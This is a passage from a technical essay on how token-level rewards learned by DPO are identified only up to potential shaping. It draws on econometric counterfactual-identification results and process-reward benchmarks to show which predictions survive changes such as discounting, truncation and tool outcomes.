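A second kind of test measures how often the response the judge prefers has the higher total reward. In Jiang's comparison, DPO-BMC ranked 73.60% of pairs correctly and DPO 72.19%, and the average reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses was 0.74 for DPO-BMC and 0.54 for DPO. Such a test can show that a model has learned the returns better, but it can't distinguish between equivalent divisions of the return among tokens, because they all give the same ranking.

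Ranking accuracy also doesn't guarantee good writing. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Shi and colleagues that a model doesn't necessarily perform better when preferred responses get higher rewards, or when the reward gap between preferred and rejected responses is larger. They attribute this partly to the difference between scoring finished text and writing it from left to right, where an early mistake affects everything that follows.

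In 2025, Razin and colleagues compared how well implicit rewards and ordinary reward models generalize. Ordinary reward models calculate a score from the network's internal representation of the response. The implicit rewards relied more on particular words and tended to be less accurate on new data, especially when the wording changed. This makes sense because DPO raises the probability of the exact tokens in a preferred response. If the judge prefers "Yes, that is right", the model does not necessarily also raise the probability of "Correct", which means the same thing. A high token reward may therefore reflect familiar wording rather than the idea it expresses.

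### Whether token rewards find known errors

To test whether a method credits the right part of a text, we need labels produced independently of the method. Jiang's thesis shows the token rewards from DPO and DPO-BMC for one pair of responses to a question about sorting five numbers. Like the coloured summaries of Rafailov and colleagues, this picture shows what the rewards look like but not how often they are right.

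Larger tests label the steps of a solution rather than its tokens. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), each mathematical solution in ProcessBench is labeled with its first wrong step or as having no errors. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a method's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on correct solutions. A method that never reports an error therefore scores zero, even though it is right about every correct solution.

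In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on a large number of step labels, had the best overall result on ProcessBench. The paper's own method beat it by 4.2% on one problem set. A model trained on automatically generated step labels did very poorly. At least in this comparison, collecting judgments of individual steps was the most reliable way to train a model to find errors.

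Jia and colleagues trained on solutions from the Math-Shepherd dataset, discarding its step labels and keeping only whether each final answer was right. They report that their weakest-link method located errors better than other methods that learn only from outcomes. This is more relevant to credit assignment than a higher win rate would be, because the model had to learn to locate errors without step labels.

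*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tests ordinary reward models on ProcessBench by measuring how much the score changes from the end of one step to the end of the next. Comparisons of complete responses don't determine these changes. When a B follows an opening A, the score would stay the same on the late split and fall by 2 on the early one. If such changes do locate errors in practice, the reason is how the network generalizes to unfinished text or how developers trained it. For each model, the paper uses the rule and threshold that gave the best result on one of the benchmark's own problem sets, so the score on that set may be too high.

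Tests also differ in what counts as finding an error. According to *GPRM* (2026), ProcessBench requires finding only the earliest critical error, while PRMBench requires finding the first error and all the others. If the second step of a calculation contains a mistake and the third step correctly uses the wrong result, someone could label only the second step as wrong, or both. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that use tools, compares labels that carry an error forward to later steps with labels assigned to each step separately.

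For tokens, too, the location of the error depends on how it is defined. With the second reference model in the toy example, DPO gives the two tokens of AB rewards of −0.28 and −0.49, while TDPO gives them −0.4 and −0.2. If the error is the first token that makes the best return impossible, it is B, which has DPO's lowest reward. If the error is the token that most reduces the average return when the reference model finishes the text, it is A, which has TDPO's lowest reward. A test therefore needs a definition of the error before it can show which method is better.

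## Which predictions survive the ambiguity, 2014 to 2026

Economists usually estimate a table of utilities to predict what people would do after some change, such as a new tax. Many tables that fit the same data may give the same prediction. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, call a prediction identified if every model consistent with the data implies the same response to the change. We can therefore check whether each prediction is identified without first finding the true rewards.

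### Subsidies in dollars and in percentages

*Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013; journal version 2014) studies firms that decide in each period whether to be active in a market. A firm pays an entry cost when it starts and a fixed cost in every active period, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. Researchers can't recover these three amounts separately from the firm's decisions, so they usually set one to zero. The paper works out what the estimates of the other two then mean.

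Suppose a firm needs a machine that costs 100 to buy and 2 per period to maintain, and that it can always resell for 60. Let γ be 0.95. If we set the scrap value to zero, we estimate an entry cost of 40, because the firm eventually gets 60 back, and a fixed cost of 5, because keeping the machine for another period also delays the resale. If we set the fixed cost to zero instead, we estimate an entry cost of 140, which includes all future maintenance. Both models predict exactly the entry and exit that we observe.

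If the government pays 10 towards the cost of entry, both models correctly predict the response, because we add the same known amount to each. But if the government pays 10% of the entry cost, the subsidy is actually worth 10, while it is worth 4 in the first model and 14 in the second. In a similar numerical exercise by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, setting fixed costs to zero exaggerated the effect of a percentage subsidy on how often firms entered and left, and setting scrap values to zero could give an effect in the wrong direction. This can happen when the estimated entry cost is negative, because a percentage subsidy then works as a tax.

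Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same contrast in a model of American farmland, in which owners decide whether to plant crops. An earlier study by Scott had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used land prices as additional evidence and rejected those restrictions. The two versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to an increase in the cost of replanting, which resembles a fertilizer tax.

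### Which changes leave the prediction alone

If we know the discount factor and how actions change the state, any two reward tables that fit the same choices differ by potential shaping. A prediction about choices after we change the rewards, options or discount factor survives if the two tables still differ by potential shaping. They do if we add the same known bonus to both tables, which leaves their difference unchanged, or multiply every reward by the same positive number, which only rescales the potentials. They also do if we remove an option. They generally don't if we multiply only some of the rewards. A new discount factor generally changes the predictions too, because the potentials cancel only under the old one.

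We can check this on the toy writer. The table shows her log-odds of opening with A after she has adjusted to each change.

| Change | Late split | Early split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| No second A allowed after an opening A | −1.69 | −1.69 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for every B | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Every reward doubled | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Only negative rewards doubled | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| γ lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

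A developer who has learned token rewards can add a fixed per-token penalty for length, or forbid a phrase and retrain, regardless of how the rewards divide credit among tokens. Switching to another reference model is also safe, since it only adds a known amount to each token's reward. Doubling the penalty on bad tokens is not safe, because which tokens count as bad differs from one possible reward table to another.

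Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that known additions and changes in overall level or scale are the only payoff changes for which predictions survive however actions affect the state. Earlier papers, including those by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki and by Norets and Tang in 2014, had shown that predictions survive for known additions but generally not for changes in how actions affect the state. A prediction about a new option survives only if the option's payoff and effects on the state combine those of existing options in a particular way. We therefore usually can't predict from past behaviour alone how an agent would use an entirely new tool.

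The problem with percentages also affects Rust's forecasts of how many engines the bus company would replace if replacement became more expensive. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if replacement costs may have depended on mileage to begin with, the company's choices don't identify how it would respond to a 10% rise in those costs. Rust could make the forecast because he assumed that replacement cost the same at every mileage.

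We also can't always predict how much better off someone will be, even when we can predict what they will do. If we double all the toy writer's rewards, we can predict what she writes but not how much she gains, because her gain depends on the level of her returns, which we don't know.

If nothing changes, the ambiguity is harmless for choosing the best behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a reward inferred from softmax behaviour ranks every policy correctly in the same environment, provided the behaviour follows the softmax model. Van der Laan and colleagues prove a stronger result: using the log of each observed choice probability as the reward gives the exact difference in value between any two policies. That reward is good enough for this purpose, even though we earlier called it implausible as an account of anyone's tastes.

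### Discounting, cutting and mixing token rewards

We saw earlier that rewards learned with γ = 1 can favour the wrong response once we lower the discount factor. To see how this depends on the division of credit, call the new factor γ′ and let *a* and *b* be the rewards that a table gives to the openings A and B. The second tokens must then be worth 2 − a in AA and 1 − b in BA, so the discounted return of AA exceeds that of BA by

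γ′ + (1 − γ′)(a − b).

With γ′ = 1, the difference is 1, whatever the unknown *a* and *b* are. With γ′ = 0.3, it depends on them. The rewards from direct preference optimization (DPO) give a − b = 0.43 under the uniform reference model and −0.51 under the one that rarely writes a second A, so AA is ahead by 0.60 in the first case and behind by 0.05 in the second, although both models learned from the same judge.

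In longer texts, a discount factor much closer to 1 than 0.3 can produce the same reversal. If 120 neutral tokens separated the two choices, γ′ = 0.99 would be enough, because 0.99¹²⁰ is about 0.3.

Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the discount factor, however small, some reward that fits the behaviour is as wrong as possible by their measure, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. In the formula above, γ′ = 0.999 makes the last term small only if a − b is moderate, and the data don't rule out a value of −10,000. With DPO's convention, a − b can't exceed the range of the returns, so a very small change in γ causes only limited error.

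We can also report a range when a prediction depends on the division of credit. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) studies how much we can still learn in such cases. Suppose we assume that the rewards for the two toy openings differ by at most 0.5. Then with γ′ = 0.5, AA beats BA by between 0.25 and 0.75, so we can recommend AA without knowing the exact rewards.

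Cutting a response short causes a similar problem, because the potential of the last prefix no longer cancels. Suppose a length limit stops the toy writer after one token and we add up the rewards so far. The two openings tie under the late split, and A leads by 1 under the early split. A leads by 0.43 under the first DPO table, but B leads by 0.51 under the second. To correct this, we add the best total still obtainable from that prefix, calculated from the *same* table. For the second DPO table, this gives −0.28 + 1.51 for A and 0.22 + 0 for B, so A leads by 1, as it does under the other three tables after the same correction.

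A value estimate taken from another table would not work. If readers will receive the unfinished text, no correction of this kind is enough, because we need to know what the judge thinks of that text as a final answer.

Adding credits from models with different reference models can give the wrong reward gap even between complete responses. Suppose we take the first token's credit from the uniform DPO table and the second token's from the other table. AA then scores 0.19 + 1.51 = 1.70 and BA scores −0.24, a gap of 1.94 when the judge's gap is 1. If we swap the two sources, the gap shrinks to 0.06. A developer might mix credits by accident when scoring different parts of a long answer with different models. Averaging two complete tables avoids this problem, since the average is a shaped version of the original reward.

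### Tool results and user replies

Appending a token to a prefix has only one possible result, but a model that runs a search or asks the user a question can't control what comes back. Suppose a search succeeds half the time during training. The reward for searching could be 1 whether or not it succeeds, or it could be 11 for a success and −9 for a failure. Both average 1, so the model would behave the same under either. If the search tool succeeds 60% of the time after deployment, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 3.

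We could make the deployment average any number *L*. A reward of 5L − 4 for success and 6 − 5L for failure averages 1 in training and *L* in deployment. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues gives the general result. Whenever the training and deployment dynamics differ, we can choose any average reward for deployment and find a reward function that produces it while leaving every training average unchanged. Data that reveal only the training averages, such as an agent's choices, can't rule that function out. As with discounting, this holds even when the two environments differ only slightly.

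The theorem assumes that the reward can depend on the next state, which here is the search result. If the reward can depend only on the current state and the action, we can no longer raise it for one result and lower it for another.

A milder problem remains. Suppose an agent can answer from memory, which is worth 1, or search first. In one reward table, searching itself earns nothing, and the final answer is worth 2 after a successful search and 0 after a failed one. In another, searching is worth 1 and the answer after it is worth nothing. At a success rate of 50%, the agent is indifferent between searching and using its memory under both tables. At 90%, searching is better by 0.8 under the first table, but the agent is still indifferent under the second. This is why predictions about changed transitions don't generally survive in the economists' models.

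A judge who reads the complete transcript, including the search result, can tell these two tables apart. In the first table, a transcript with a successful search is worth 2 more than one with a failed search, while in the second they are worth the same. For text without random results, observing the writer's choices left the same ambiguity as asking the judge. Here the ambiguity differs, because the agent's choices reveal only an average over the possible results, while the judge sees each result separately.

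Complete transcripts are enough to predict the best behaviour at a new success rate. By the earlier theorem on complete sequences, the judge's comparisons determine the rewards of steps that can occur, up to potential shaping. The potentials cancel along each transcript, so the prediction holds even if the transcripts occur at different frequencies. But the judge has to see every kind of result that the agent may encounter later. If the search tool never returned a false result in training, we can't infer from the comparisons what the agent should do with one.

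### Watching one agent in several environments

We could also reduce the ambiguity by observing the same agent in several environments. Skalse and Abate credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) with showing that this narrows the set of possible rewards.

The search example shows how this works. Let the rewards be *c* for searching, *h* for the answer after a success, *m* for the answer after a failure and 1 for answering from memory. If the search succeeds with probability *p*, a softmax agent's log-odds of searching are

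c + p h + (1 − p) m − 1.

Suppose the log-odds are 0 when *p* = 0.5 and 0.8 when *p* = 0.9. Then *h* − *m* = 0.8/0.4 = 2, which rules out the second table. But we could raise *h* and *m* by 1 and lower *c* by 1 without changing the agent's behaviour at any success rate. Observing the agent at two success rates therefore leaves the same ambiguity as having a judge compare the transcripts.

Collecting more prompts doesn't provide new environments in this sense, because each prompt starts a new tree of prefixes with its own rewards. To separate the reward for an opening from the rewards that follow it, we would have to change how much the future matters. For example, we could tell the toy writer that her text will stop after the first token half the time. This would have the same effect as γ = 0.5 in the table above, where the late split gives log-odds of 0.22 and the early split 0.72, so we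 could tell from her choices which split was right. However, this works only if a text that stops early is worth exactly the rewards collected up to that point, which isn't true for people who dislike unfinished sentences.

### Estimates from the combined methods

Rawat and Rust see promise in combining the economists' two-step methods with model-free learning from machine learning. One such method comes from Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), and Kang also presents it in the lecture note used earlier. The method fits the value of each option with two losses. The first measures how well the values predict the observed choices, which determines the differences between options in each state. The second measures how far the values depart from the soft Bellman equation. An anchor action with a known reward in every state then supplies the levels of the values, which the choices alone do not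 determine.

The second loss needs a correction when the next state is random. If a search leads to a value of 2 or 0 with equal probability, its expected value is 1, so even the correct estimate differs from each observed result by 1. The average squared error is then 1 when it should be zero, and a network could reduce it by wrongly treating success and failure as equally valuable. The method estimates this excess error and removes it. For text without tools or users, the next prefix is certain, so no correction is needed.

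Van der Laan and colleagues observe that flexible methods for inferring rewards, such as neural networks, generally lack valid confidence intervals. Their own method, first posted in December 2025, is meant to provide them. They estimate rewards using the normalization introduced earlier, which assumes that the average reward under an anchor policy is known. They need no normalization to estimate the difference between the values of two policies.

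The method starts with flexible estimates of the choice probabilities and of how actions change the state. Errors in these estimates would normally carry over into the final answer, so the method adds a correction that cancels the largest part of the resulting error. The remaining error depends on squares and products of the original errors. If each estimate is off by about 1%, the remaining error is on the order of 0.01%, which can be small compared with sampling noise.

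The resulting intervals cover the uncertainty from having a limited number of observed sequences, but not uncertainty about γ, the softmax model or any normalization, all of which we assume. Suppose we have 1,000 independent comparisons of each relevant pair of toy responses. If we assume B is worth zero everywhere, the difference in reward between opening with A and opening with B is the return of AB minus that of BB, and its 95% interval is about −1 ± 0.14. If we instead assume A is worth zero everywhere, the difference is the return of AA minus that of BA, and its interval is about 1 ± 0.14. Each interval is correct under its own assumptions, but the two don't overlap.

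The method of van der Laan and colleagues also uses observed actions, so we can't apply it directly to preference labels. We would have to replace the model of token choices with a model of the judge's choice between two responses, and derive a new correction for the errors in that model. The confidence intervals would have to account for verdicts that share a judge or a prompt. Their theory also assumes that γ is below one and that every option has some minimum probability in every state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, most of them rarely appropriate, that minimum would be tiny.

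One part would be easier because we don't have to estimate how appending a token changes a prefix. A sensible first target would be the difference in average return between two language models answering the same prompts. The judge's comparisons determine that difference if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the compared pairs cover both models' responses. The difference is the same under any normalization of token rewards.
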